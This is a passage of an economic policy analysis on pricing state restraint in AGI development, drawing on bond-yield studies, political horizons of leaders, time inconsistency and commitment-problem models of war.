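A government that comes to expect AGI sooner may also have to change its discount rate. Under the Ramsey rule, the rate rises with expected growth, and many people who expect AGI soon also expect it to speed up growth. A shorter timeline would then bring the benefits of AGI closer but also make the government discount them more steeply. Economists disagree about how much the rate would rise, and some think it would fall.

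### Why people might save less

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect AI to transform the world soon have less reason to save, whether they are hopeful or afraid. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years gains little from saving, because an extra pound will matter less by then, and someone who expects AI to kill everyone gains nothing from it. If enough people save less for either reason, real interest rates rise, because borrowers must offer more interest to attract savings.

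In the simplest version, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds one point to the real rate. With pure impatience of 1% and growth of 30% a year, a common benchmark for an AI-driven boom, the real rate would be 31%.

Chow and his colleagues tested the link between expected growth and real interest rates, using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecasts by one percentage point, real rates rose by between 0.2 and 1 point, averaging about half a point. Changes in forecasts explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates. The sample excludes surveys in which expected growth had moved by more than half a point since the previous survey, so it is little help in predicting the effect of a jump of eight or twenty-eight points.

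The evidence on fear is thinner, and most of it concerns individual deaths. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on schooling. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both results fit the theory, but neither shows what a whole society would do if it feared extinction.

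Chow and colleagues also describe cases in which growth would not raise rates. If people care only about how they compare with others, a boom that lifts everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. Similarly, if a government wants AGI mainly to keep up with its rivals, expecting a boom might not make it discount the prize any faster. Growth may also bring new goods that keep extra money useful. Nicholas Decker makes a similar point in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. He argues that if future money buys much better things, people may save more, so falling interest rates could be a sign that AGI is coming.

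### Inferring a timeline from bond yields

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used real interest rates to infer what investors expected from AI. If investors expected either a boom or a catastrophe, long-term real rates would be high, but Britain sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4% in 2021, and the American thirty-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within thirty to fifty years or investors were badly underestimating it. They thought investors were decisively rejecting timelines of under ten years.

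They also fitted a line through past real rates and later growth. At the end of 2022 it implied average growth over the next ten years of 2.6% in the United States and 0.7% in Britain, though they warned against taking these figures seriously. By June 2026 Britain's ten-year real yield had risen from −0.2% to 1.7%. On the same line, that implies growth of about 2.7%, still far from a boom, although the yield predates METR's November report on Anthropic.

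One reply is that the market is wrong. Chow and colleagues accept that this is possible and estimate that investors who recognized the error could make at least $1 trillion from US government bonds alone. But a trader who bets on higher rates may wait years to be proved right, and money won shortly before an extinction is worth nothing. Traders may therefore have less incentive than usual to correct the price.

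A second reply is that interest rates can be low even when investors see a sizeable chance of a boom. Suppose investors are buying a thirty-year bond, their impatience is 1%, and each point of growth adds a point to the rate they want. If they are sure of 1% growth, the bond yields 2%. Now suppose they see a 10% chance of 30% growth a year. The bond's payment would be almost worthless to them in that boom, so they will pay about a tenth less for it today. Spread over thirty years, this adds only 0.35 points to the yield. If they also see a 10% chance that people will get 2% poorer every year, the yield falls to 1.85%, below the original 2%, because they would value savings highly in a long decline.

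By the same arithmetic, an even chance of the boom adds 2.3 points to the thirty-year yield, but more than six points to a ten-year yield if the boom starts at once. Low yields are thus reasonable evidence that investors do not expect an imminent boom, but poor evidence against a one in ten chance of AGI within a few decades.

A latecomer's treasury should be wary of using bond yields to forecast AGI. Yields depend on the chance of AGI, its expected effect on growth, and who expects to benefit. If investors expected AGI in 2029 but thought it would add only one percentage point to growth, yields would barely change.

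### Who gets the gains

Faster growth leads to higher rates only if bond buyers expect a share of it. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has written two papers that reach opposite results.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which AI takes over all human work on the day it arrives, and the wages go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of the AI workforce depends on how much capital it owns that day. In the main case the share is proportional to capital, so a household with 10% more capital controls 10% more of the AI workforce.

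Households therefore compete to own capital before AGI arrives. They all save more, which lowers the ordinary return on capital, and nobody gains an advantage because everyone does the same. Interest rates still rise. Bonds earn no share of the AI workforce, so a household will lend only if the interest makes up for the share it gives up. One-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% when the shares don't depend on wealth.

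These figures depend on the strong assumptions that productivity growth jumps to 30% a year after AI arrives and that every household shares the AI timelines of either Metaculus or Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who specialises in such forecasts. Maresca notes that the average household probably believes something quite different.

Maresca's later paper finds the reverse. In its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

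The result changes with the assumption about who gets richer. In the 2025 model, the households' efforts cancel out and all of them share in the growth. Andrews and Farboodi explain in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (July 2026) that in the later model, good news about AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less, so they save more and accept a lower rate. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) makes a similar assumption. Its typical investor loses wages and consumption to the owners of private AI capital and buys AI shares as insurance, but cannot insure fully because much of that capital is closed to outside investors.

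Chow and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accept that inequality would dampen the rise in rates but think the effect is easy to exaggerate, because asset prices mostly reflect the wishes of the wealthy and growth of 30% a year would probably benefit almost everyone. Their answer is weaker if the owners of AI hold shares and leave bonds to pension funds and cautious savers. It's also weaker for growth of 11%, because the gains could more plausibly go to a narrow group.

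Countries might differ in the same way households do. A country whose companies expect to own AGI has reason to expect rapid growth and discount the future more steeply. A country that expects AGI to destroy its export industries while the profits go abroad has reason to discount the future less, and to value having its own AGI as insurance. Two governments with the same AGI timeline could therefore change their discount rates in opposite directions.

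### Bond yields around new AI models

In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) looked for direct evidence in the bond market. They listed 18 major releases in 2023 and 2024 by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. Two fell on the same day, and 15 of the 17 dates had enough data on either side. They compared US Treasury yields 15 trading days before each release with yields up to 15 trading days after it.

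Long-term yields fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points, starting about seven trading days before the release. In a test using 5,000 sets of random dates, the probability of such a change arising by chance was 2% to 3% for bonds of ten years or more. Over a shorter window of five days either side of the release, the probability was 11% to 12%, too high to rule out luck.

The direction is the opposite of what Chow and his colleagues would predict from good news about AI. In a simple model, this means investors came to expect slower growth, or thought an extreme outcome such as extinction or limitless abundance less likely. The authors had expected unusually large moves in either direction, but found moves of ordinary size, mostly in the same direction.

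The 2026 paper, a revision of the first, covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025 and drops DeepSeek. It again finds that yields fell by more than 0.1 points at some maturities, for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by how the Metaculus forecast for general AI moved afterward. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected it sooner, and showed no reliable change around the 13 after which they expected it later. This makes it harder to argue that yields fell simply because the new models disappointed investors.

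Other news could explain part of the pattern. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-4 and Claude on 14 March 2023, and bank failures send investors into government bonds, which lowers yields. More than half of the release dates are in 2025, so their windows overlap. The authors controlled for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news, and compared the releases with dates of Federal Reserve meetings, data releases and bond auctions. The fall in yields remained at long maturities. It also remained when they dropped any single date, but dropping certain pairs or trios made it statistically insignificant.

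The result is weaker in a test that allows one laboratory's release to speed up another's. For the releases that brought forecasts forward, the probability of a chance result is 3% over the shorter window and 12% over the longer one, after correcting for the number of bonds tested. The share price of Nvidia, whose chips most of these laboratories use, did not clearly move around the releases. That is odd if the releases carried important news about AI, although it is hard to predict how such news would affect share prices.

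Two follow-ups in 2026 reuse much of the same evidence. A study by Björkegren, described by Andrews and Farboodi, finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones. This would fit the idea that ownership matters, since open models let more people share the gains, but it could also be chance in a small sample. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an article in the newsletter The Two Cents written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, finds that the ten-year yield fell 0.07 points over three days and 0.09 over fifteen around 17 releases.

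The article attributes the fall in yields to the government's finances. When growth speeds up, American tax revenue rises much faster than spending, so the government can repay its debts more easily and investors accept a lower yield. By its estimate, an extra tenth of a percentage point of productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US debt. In that case, yields could fall on good news about AI without any change in how people value the future, so a payer should not count the fall as a change in the discount rate. However, the cost of insuring US debt against default mostly did not change around the releases, so lower default risk probably doesn't fully explain the fall.

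Whatever the cause, the measured effect is small. If AGI is five years away, a 0.12-point fall in the discount rate raises the price a near-frontier state would ask for restraint by about half a point out of 100.

### The two effects on the price

Suppose the near-frontier state from the earlier examples shortens its timeline from fifteen years to five. At a discount rate of 3.5%, its price of restraint rises from 59 to 83. If it also expects growth of 10% a year instead of 2%, and its discount rate rises by a point for each extra point of growth, the rate becomes 11.5% and the price is 56, slightly below the original 59. Expected growth of about 9% would leave the price at 59. For the latecomer, the shorter timeline and the higher discount rate both lower the price, which falls from 46 to 22.

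The table shows both prices with AGI five years away, assuming that the prize stays at 100 and that Maresca's one-year rates last all five years.

| Effect of expecting AGI on the discount rate | Rate | Near-frontier state's price | Latecomer's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 83 | 33 |
| Half a point for each extra point of growth, as in the survey data | 7.7% | 67 | 27 |
| One point for each extra point of growth | 11.5% | 56 | 22 |
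| Competition to own AI capital | 10% to 16% | 60 to 45 | 24 to 18 |
| Safe rate falls to zero | 0% | 99 | 39 |

The bottom row assumes that the state treats its prize as a safe asset. In the same model, investors demand a return on shares more than 20 percentage points above the return on safe assets. A state that valued its AGI programme like shares would discount at 20% or more and ask for at most 37. A state that saw AGI as protection against losing its industries would ask for closer to 99.

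The timing of the boom also matters, because the discount rate for a gain five years away depends on growth during those five years. If growth speeds up only after AGI, a near-frontier state that would receive the whole prize as soon as AGI arrives should still ask 83. If the prize is instead a stream of profits over the following decades, the boom will reduce the present value of the later profits.

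Faster growth may also make the prize bigger. An economy that grows by 10% a year for five years instead of 2% ends up 49% larger. If the prize grows in proportion, it rises from 100 to 149, and the near-frontier state's price goes back up from 56 to 83. The bigger prize exactly offsets the higher discount rate because the example adds one point to the rate for each point of growth. With the British Treasury's newer assumption of 1.25 points per point of growth, the rate would be 13.5% and the price about 75.

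Expecting a 1% yearly chance of extinction adds about one point to the discount rate without making the prize any larger, so it lowers the near-frontier state's price from 83 to 79.

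## Do leaders discount the future faster than their states?

Treasury manuals and bond yields show how a country values the future, but the president or party leader who signs an agreement may leave office long before AGI arrives. Leaders who care mainly about their own time in office will accept less in exchange for their country's restraint than the country would, and they will offer less for the restraint of others.

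### Adding the chance of losing office

Suppose a leader has the same chance, h, of losing office each year. The probability of still being in office after T years is e^(−hT). A leader who counts only what happens in office multiplies the prize by this probability as well as by the ordinary discount factor, e^(−rT). The product is e^(−(r + h)T), so the leader behaves like a state with a discount rate of r + h.

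If r is 3.5% and h is 12%, the leader discounts at 15.5%. The table compares the prices, with the prize still at 100.

| Who sets the price | AGI in 3 years | AGI in 10 years | AGI in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-frontier state | 85.5 | 70.5 | 35.0 |
| Its leader | 59.7 | 21.2 | 1.0 |
| Latecomer | 23.3 | 44.5 | 33.3 |
| Its leader | 16.3 | 13.4 | 0.9 |

Such a leader will sell distant options for less than they are worth to his country. If AGI is ten years away and a payer offers the leader of the near-frontier state 30, he gains by accepting, although his country gives up something worth 70.5. His successors and their citizens bear the loss.

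The same leader will not pay much for another state's restraint if the benefit is years away. Suppose that restraint would spare his country a harm of 150 in ten years. The country should pay up to 106 today, but he would pay only 32, far less than the 70.5 that a patient near-frontier state would want. If the seller's leader is just as insecure and asks for 21.2, the two can make a deal that the seller's country would have refused.

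Climate policy has a similar problem. In the simulations behind *Greenhouse gases mitigation. Global externalities and policymakers short termism* (2023), a policy brief from LEAP at Luiss University in Rome, small differences in how far ahead policymakers looked led to markedly different outcomes. But even the less short-sighted policymakers produced severe warming when they did not coordinate.

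A payer's leader might be more generous with instalments than with an upfront payment, because most of the instalments would come out of his successors' budgets. With AGI ten years away, he would agree to pay 6.3 a year until then, half of what his country should be willing to pay. The recipient would then have to trust his successors to keep paying, although they had never agreed to do so.

### How often leaders leave

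Dividing the number of departures in public records of officeholders by the number of years gives a rough value for h, the average yearly chance of leaving office. The last two columns show the price each leader would ask if the country were near the frontier.

| Leaders | Period | Departures | Yearly chance of leaving | Price, AGI in 3 years | Price, AGI in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British prime ministers | 1979–2024 | 9 | 20% | 47.0 | 9.5 |
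| American presidents | 1953–2025 | 13 | 18% | 49.9 | 11.6 |
| German chancellors | 1949–2025 | 9 | 12% | 59.7 | 21.2 |
| Chinese Communist Party general secretaries | 1982–2026 | 4 | 9% | 65.3 | 28.6 |

The democratic leaders left more often, as expected, but four countries are too few to say much about types of government. The Chinese figure is also doubtful, because Deng Xiaoping held most of the real power in the 1980s without being general secretary, and the first two men to hold that post fell from power within seven years. Only two general secretaries have left in the 37 years since June 1989, or about 5% a year.

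The averages also leave out the timing of departures. Eleven of the thirteen American departures fell on a scheduled inauguration day. A president's chance of leaving is close to zero for most of a term and then jumps, so a constant h overstates how heavily a president discounts next year and may understate how heavily he discounts the year after the next election.

Economists have long argued that a secure ruler has reason to look after his country's future, because he expects to collect some of the gains. By that reasoning, an autocrat who expected to rule for decades would ask nearly the full price for restraint. But few autocrats can be sure of decades in power, and one who loses power may also lose his freedom. He might then value AGI mainly as a way to stay in office, in which case even a payment his country found generous would not satisfy him.

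### What legislators do as elections approach

If leaders simply discounted at r + h, those closest to leaving should be the most short-sighted. Voting in the United States Congress offers a way to check this. *Policymakers' Horizon and Trade Reforms* (Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi, 2014) examines 29 votes on major bills to liberalise trade between 1973 and 2005. Senators serve six years and a third of the seats come up for election every two years, so the paper can compare votes on the same bill by senators who would soon face voters and senators who had longer. Many senators voted on several bills, so it can also compare the same senator's votes over time.

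Senators in the last two years of a term were about 8 percentage points less likely to support a trade bill than those in their first two years, against an average probability of 84%. (The published figure of about ten points comes from dividing 8 by 84.) Comparing each senator with his or her own earlier votes gives a drop of about 9 points. Hillary Clinton, for example, backed four trade bills in the first four years of her first term and opposed both that came up in the last two. Members of the House, who are never more than two years from an election, voted much like senators in the last two years of a term.

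The drop disappeared among senators who were retiring, and among the few who had won their seats by more than 60 points. Two of the votes took place in December, after an election but before the new members arrived, and none of the defeated senators voted against the bill. A retiring senator has almost no time left in office, so the r + h rule would predict the opposite. Conconi and colleagues suggest that voters remember recent votes best and that a minority who dislike trade care about it intensely, so senators who need those voters become protectionist as an election approaches.

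Elections can also push politicians to favour the long term. Related work finds that senators take greener positions as elections approach, as well as more pro-gun ones. The effect on AI restraint would depend on which voters cared enough about it to change their vote, and there is no record of such votes to study.

### Whether short horizons hurt cooperation

The fear of losing office can help keep leaders from breaking an agreement. *Policymakers' Horizon and the Sustainability of International Cooperation* (Conconi and Sahuguet, 2009) models two countries that would each gain by cheating once but lose if both cheated from then on. Their leaders serve limited terms that voters can renew. In the model, cooperation is easier to sustain between these leaders than between leaders who live forever, because a leader who wants another term has something extra to lose. An earlier version, *Re-election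 Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation* (Sahuguet and Conconi), finds that the most efficient cooperation is possible only if leaders can be re-elected.

The result weakens when voters mostly remember recent events. Leaders may then collude across borders to get each other re-elected, and term limits may help cooperation.

Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi (2015), in *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits and the Sustainability of Peace*, apply the idea to war. Suppose two countries each have wealth of 100. A surprise attack captures 30 and costs 20, so the attacker has 110 in that period. In every later period both countries fight, and each has 80. If each period is worth half as much as the one before it, lasting peace is worth 200 to a country and attacking is worth 190. But if one country's leader feels only half the costs of war, attacking is worth 210 to him, so he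 will attack unless doing so would lose him an office he values at more than 10.

Data from 1816 to 2001 fit this account fairly well. With controls for factors such as distance, alliances and military balance, the estimated yearly chance of a military dispute between two democracies without term limits is 0.16%. If at least one of the leaders cannot run again, it is 0.53%, about the same as for two autocracies (0.57%). For a democracy and an autocracy it is 0.63%.

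These findings are correlations based on rare events. Voters are also more likely to notice a war than a secret training run, so a leader who quietly broke an AI agreement might never face the punishment that deters war in the model.

Departing senators supported trade bills that colleagues eligible for re-election opposed, while presidents who could not run again were more likely to be involved in conflicts. The two findings are compatible if officials follow their own preferences once they face no more elections. Someone paying for AI restraint would therefore learn more from what a departing leader wants for the country than from how many months remain in the term.

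### Governments that expect to return

A party differs from an individual leader because it can lose power and win it back. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties*, work out what this does to its view of the future. Let b be the value to a party of a unit of money it controls, Δ the value it loses when a rival controls the money instead, and p the probability that the party will be in power at any later date. The party then multiplies the value of all future money by

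β = (b − (1 − p)Δ) / b.

If a party expects to govern half the time, and money in its rival's hands is worth 40% less to it, β is 0.8. On top of ordinary discounting, the party marks down money by a fifth whether it comes next year or in thirty years. Furusawa and Lai also find, in a two-party model, that the party in power is biased towards the present in this way.

This correction is much milder than r + h when AGI is distant. At a β of 0.8 and a 3.5% discount rate, the near-frontier state's governing party would ask 68 with AGI three years away, 56 at ten years and 28 at thirty. The individual leader would ask 60, 21 and 1. The party's equivalent constant yearly discount rate falls from about 11% over three years to 4.2% over thirty. The markdown may not apply to national security at all, because a party might value protection from a hostile rival equally in and out of office, just as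 pollution harms it equally in Harstad and Kessler's model.

The one-off markdown makes a government's plans unstable. Suppose a step towards restraint costs 10 and brings a financial gain of 12 five years later. Discounted at 3.5% a year, that gain is worth 10.1 when the cost falls due. While the step lies in the future, the government marks down the cost and the gain equally, so the step looks worthwhile. When the date arrives, the government counts the cost in full but still marks down the gain, to 8.1, so it puts off the step. Economists call such preferences time-inconsistent. *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy* (2026), a review of research on climate policy, still counts time inconsistency among the field's central problems.

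A government that foresees the problem can try to constrain its successors' choices. In *Technology and Time Inconsistency*, Harstad (2020) shows that politicians who fear losing power have a reason to subsidise technology that will make later politicians want to act as the current ones would. Green technology does this by making emissions cuts cheaper. The best subsidies are larger for technologies that mature slowly and for those further up the supply chain, such as basic research, because these influence more later decisions. Fear of losing power can justify subsidies about as large as the ones economists usually justify by pollution.

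The effect does not depend entirely on elections. An earlier version, Harstad's *Investment Policy for Time-Inconsistent Discounters* (2015), derives it from ordinary human impatience, which is stronger over short periods. The paper cites one estimate that people discount the future at 15% a year in the short term and 3.8% in the long term.

Tools for checking what other countries' data centres are doing might be the AI equivalent of green technology, since they would make restraint easier for a later government to maintain. A government that wanted its successors to race could build data centres and power stations instead. In Harstad's 2015 paper, a government worried about emissions should tax comparable investments, such as drilling equipment.

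A treaty can also bind successors, so a government might accept less money for restraint if it wanted to commit the next one. Harstad and Kessler find that this motive makes larger agreements possible, but only when most of the harm stays at home. Without present bias, no more than three countries join an ambitious treaty. With a β of 0.8, as many as eight join if each country's pollution does a tenth as much harm to any other country as it does at home. If the harm is equal everywhere, the limit returns to three, however unstable domestic politics is. A runaway AI system would probably be a shared danger, while accidents at a national laboratory might do mostly domestic harm. Harstad and Kessler add that governments with too much present bias break their treaties, because the punishment comes later.

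### What leaders value besides office

Many leaders care how history will judge them. If a leader gives events after leaving office half the weight of earlier events, AGI is ten years away and h is 12%, the near-frontier state's price rises from 21 to 46. But the price could fall instead, because a leader who wants to be remembered for a historic treaty might accept less to get one.

Officials and legislators who stay longer than the leader can also hold out for a better price. How much they matter depends partly on whom the leader has to please. Conconi and colleagues summarise the selectorate theory of the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, in which leaders survive by satisfying a winning coalition of key supporters. An autocrat can reward his small coalition with private goods, but a democratic leader's coalition is too large for that and wants policies that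 succeed. An autocrat might therefore accept a payment that he could share among a few hundred people, even if the prize was worth far more to the country. A payer that took advantage of this would have a promise only from that ruler and his supporters, and the next ruler might owe those supporters nothing.

The r + h argument also becomes much weaker if the leader expects AGI soon. With AGI one year away, the near-frontier state would ask for 61 and its leader for 54. A president certain to be in office that year would also ask for 61.

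### The American and Chinese calendars

The Constitution bars Trump from winning a third presidential election, and his term ends on 20 January 2029. China's Communist Party is due to hold its next congress in 2027 and, if it keeps to its five-year schedule, the following one in 2032. Xi's term as state president runs until March 2028, and China removed the two-term limit on that office in 2018. These dates indicate how long each leader can expect to hold power, but not what he wants.

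Counting from December 2026, AGI in one year would arrive during both leaders' present terms. AGI in three years would arrive after Trump's term but during that of whoever leads China after the 2027 congress. An American president who counted only his own time in office would give up nothing up front for safety that began in late 2029. A Chinese leader confident of staying until 2032 would demand about 70 for the same period, given the two-year catch-up time assumed earlier for China. An American president who believed the AI Futures Project's latest forecast would have much less reason to leave the matter to a successor.

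An agreement on restraint may also depend on Congress's electoral calendar. A formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, and both chambers would have to fund yearly payments to another state. In 2027 and 2028, every member of the House and a third of the Senate will be within two years of the end of their terms. If restraint proved as awkward for them as trade, the easiest time to win their votes might be between the election on 7 November 2028 and the arrival of the new Congress in January. The next president would soon inherit an agreement that departing politicians had approved.

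## Why does restraint become harder to keep as time passes?

A government that inherits a restraint agreement will compare it with what the country could do that year without it. A price that was fair at signing may look much too low by then, because AGI is closer and its payoff is discounted less. The country may also be able to catch up faster if chips have become plentiful and developers have learned to train good models cheaply.

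### How the price drifts after signing

Suppose the latecomer signs when it expects AGI in thirty years and would need ten years to catch up. The date it forecasts for AGI doesn't change, so AGI gets a year closer every year. Its catch-up time halves every five years. The table shows the least it would accept if it negotiated a new deal at each date, with the prize still at 100.

| Years since signing | Years until AGI | Catch-up time (years) | Price at 3.5% | Price at 10% |
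|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 | 33.3 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.5 | 49.6 | 13.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.6 | 70.5 | 36.8 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.3 | 83.9 | 60.7 |

Over the first twenty years, the price of restraint roughly doubles for a state that discounts at 3.5% and rises almost eightfold for one that discounts at 10%. The more impatient state accepts a smaller payment to sign up, but that payment will later look smaller relative to what the state gave up. A payer that chose partners by price alone would therefore end up with the states most likely to break their promises.

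Much of the rise in price is ordinary interest. If the impatient latecomer had invested its 4.7 at 10% a year, it would have 35 after twenty years, nearly the new price of 36.8, so it made a fair bargain. But if it left the agreement, it would keep the 35 and could also pursue a prize worth another 36.8.

The shorter catch-up time makes leaving so attractive. If it had stayed at ten years, the latecomer would be no closer to the frontier after two decades and would have only a 63% chance of reaching it in the ten years left. Its price in year twenty would be 44.5 at the lower discount rate and 23.3 at the higher one. If the leaders had moved further ahead and doubled its catch-up time to twenty years, the prices would be 28 and 14. The patient state would then be content with the 33.3 it received, while the impatient one would still want three times its original payment.

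A state that can catch up in seven months has no reason to leave the agreement in year twenty. It could keep complying until AGI was two years away and still have a 96% chance of catching up in time. A payer might therefore see almost three decades of compliance and conclude that the agreement was safe just before it collapsed. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive would make the state leave earlier, because waiting would be too risky if AGI might be either two or ten years away.

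### What shortens the catch-up time

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, through better model designs, cleaner data and more efficient training. Estimates of the pace depend heavily on what researchers hold fixed. They can measure how much less computing power a new training method needs to match an old one on the same data, which leaves out gains from better data and from distillation. Or they can measure how soon a model trained with little computing power matches the best model of an earlier year on a range of tests. This broader measure will usually give a faster rate because it counts every improvement, along with any training aimed at the tests themselves.

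The difference compounds, so if one method estimated a threefold gain each year and another a tenfold gain, their estimates of the computing power needed after five years would differ by a factor of about 400. The broader measure is probably more relevant to a payer, because a state that breaks an agreement can use every shortcut at once.

Chips add to the effect. An agreement that lets a latecomer run AI models but not train large ones will let its stock of chips grow with demand from its hospitals and businesses. Suppose those chips would need sixteen years to train a certain model today. If the stock and the efficiency of training both double every two years, training that model would take four years if it began two years from now, and one year if it began four years from now, even if the latecomer had kept to the agreement until then. Because better algorithms weaken any limit on chips,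 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that favours a long halt, would also restrict some research.

A payment in kind also loses value over time, because the price of a fixed level of AI ability falls. Suppose a payer promises cheap access to models as good as those available at signing, and the access is initially worth 5 a year. If the market price of such models falls steadily, halving every year, the promise will be worth only about 7 in total, even if the payer keeps it forever. A recipient would do better to ask for access to the best model each year, which will cost the payer more.

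Some forces lengthen the catch-up time instead. Engineers will leave a laboratory that is not allowed to train ambitious models, and a country that later wants to restart will have to find or train new ones. The frontier also moves. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the leading training run would cost about thirteen times as much in 2028 as in 2025, so a latecomer might find the 2025 frontier much cheaper to reach but the 2028 frontier further away than ever. The catch-up time falls most reliably when the leaders have stopped too, or when AGI is a fixed threshold that they take a long time to reach. It is therefore an assumption that the catch-up time halves every five years, and it might lengthen for a latecomer that restrained itself while others raced.

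### A bargain that nobody can enforce

The changing price of restraint would matter less if some authority could enforce agreements between states. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), explains how the lack of one can cause conflict even between governments that understand each other perfectly. Both may prefer a peaceful settlement to a fight, but if one will be stronger later, it cannot commit now to accepting the same terms then, so the other may choose to fight while it still has the advantage. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

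In Fearon's account, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown, even if it does not fear an attack. Before the First World War, German and Austrian leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have gained from promising not to push too hard in the Balkans, but everyone could see that it would have little reason to keep that promise once it was stronger. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, but he thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk one.

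Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism behind several kinds of war. Two sides divide a stream of benefits, and either can fight to secure a share, which destroys some of the benefits. Let M₁ and M₂ be what each side can secure by fighting, B the value of the whole stream, and δ the present value of a unit received one period later. Bargaining breaks down when

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

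The left side measures how much stronger the rising party is about to become. The right side is what the two parties would together save by not fighting.

Suppose a payer could try to shut down the latecomer's programme by blockade or sabotage. The attempt has a 70% chance of success today but only 30% from five years on, and a confrontation destroys a fifth of the benefits. If the two sides divide 1 unit of benefits in each five-year period, confronting the latecomer now gives the payer an average of 0.56 per period. If the payer waits, it can get at most the whole unit in the first period. After that, the latecomer can demand 0.56, the average it would get from a confrontation, which leaves the payer 0.44.

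If the payer confronts the latecomer now, it gives up 0.44 in the first period and gains 0.12 in each later one. Confrontation is worthwhile if the payer discounts at less than about 4.8% a year, so a payer that discounts at 3.5% would choose it, and one that discounts at 10% would choose a deal. Patience makes a government less willing to let a rival grow in this case, although it usually makes promises easier to keep.

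By the same logic, a government that expects a latecomer's price to rise eightfold may decide that export controls today are safer than a contract to pay for restraint. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further, claiming that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state builds artificial superintelligence. Powell's condition gives this worry some support, but it requires a large and rapid shift in power. In the example, a very patient payer would confront the latecomer only if its own chance of success were about to fall by more than 25 percentage points.

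Giving a rival chips in return for restraint can create the shift in power that the giver fears. Fearon describes a similar problem in bargaining over strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, largely because its leaders thought Stalin would use them to press for more. A later model of Fearon's, which Powell describes, finds that two sides can avoid war through a series of small concessions if each one changes the balance of power only slightly. Bargaining may fail when a single concession gives one side a sudden advantage. Powell finds that if war destroys a share of what the sides are contesting, that advantage must be fairly large for bargaining to fail.

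A payer might therefore send chips in small batches, but the last batch could still matter a great deal if it completed a cluster large enough for a frontier training run. Fearon also notes that a rising state may gain by giving up some sources of its new strength. A latecomer could do this by keeping its chips in a data centre abroad, run by an operator both sides trust. Its catch-up time would then fall more slowly, and the payer would have less reason to confront it.

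### Early deals and late ones

The best evidence on when a state will trade away such an option comes from nuclear programmes. In *Give peace a (second) chance*, Bas and Coe (2018) model a state that is pursuing nuclear weapons and an adversary that wants to stop it. They find that the two can make a deal only if damaging conflict would otherwise follow. Deals are most likely early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when the adversary believes the programme is close to success, and unlikely in between. Bas and Coe found support for these predictions in the historical record of nuclear deals.

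An early deal rests on the threat of sanctions. A late deal must be more generous to the state, even though it rests on the more severe threat of immediate conflict. Between the two is a period when no deal works, probably because the programme has become too valuable for sanctions to hold the state to a modest deal, while an attack is not yet urgent enough to be a believable threat. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) describes what happens without a deal. The adversary monitors the programme imperfectly and attacks when a weapon seems imminent, but sometimes the weapon takes it by surprise.

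A state will refuse an early deal if it expects a later one that is worth more to it today. In the earlier example, the impatient latecomer would sign today for 4.7. If it expected an offer of 36.8 in twenty years, which is worth 5.0 to it today, it would hold out for at least 5.0. If it expected 60, it would want at least 8.1 now, before allowing for the cost of maintaining its programme while it waited. A payer that bought out one advanced programme on generous terms could therefore raise the price of every younger one.

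Two differences make AI a harder case. Nobody would impose sanctions on a small country over a laboratory that seemed unlikely to succeed, so under this theory too, the latecomers who would accept the least get no offers. And a nuclear programme needs plants that take years to build, while an AI programme with enough chips might become dangerous within months. Diplomats may then have too little time to reach a late deal.

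### When future punishment is enough

Even without a court, the fear of losing future benefits can keep states honest. Suppose a state that cheats gains g a year until the other side finds out and responds, which takes L years. From then on it loses ℓ a year compared with what it had under the agreement. Cheating does not pay if

g × (1 − e^(−rL)) ≤ ℓ × e^(−rL).

Rearranging gives e^(−rL) ≥ g / (g + ℓ). This is the standard condition for cooperation in repeated games, which says that the future must count for enough compared with the temptation. It also gives a deadline for the response:

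L ≤ ln(1 + ℓ/g) / r.

If a state would gain as much each year from cheating as it would lose each year after others respond, and it discounts at 3.5%, it will comply as long as the response comes within twenty years. At 10%, the response must come within about seven years. A leader who discounts at 15.5% because he may soon lose office must expect it within four and a half years. Inspectors could probably meet any of these deadlines.

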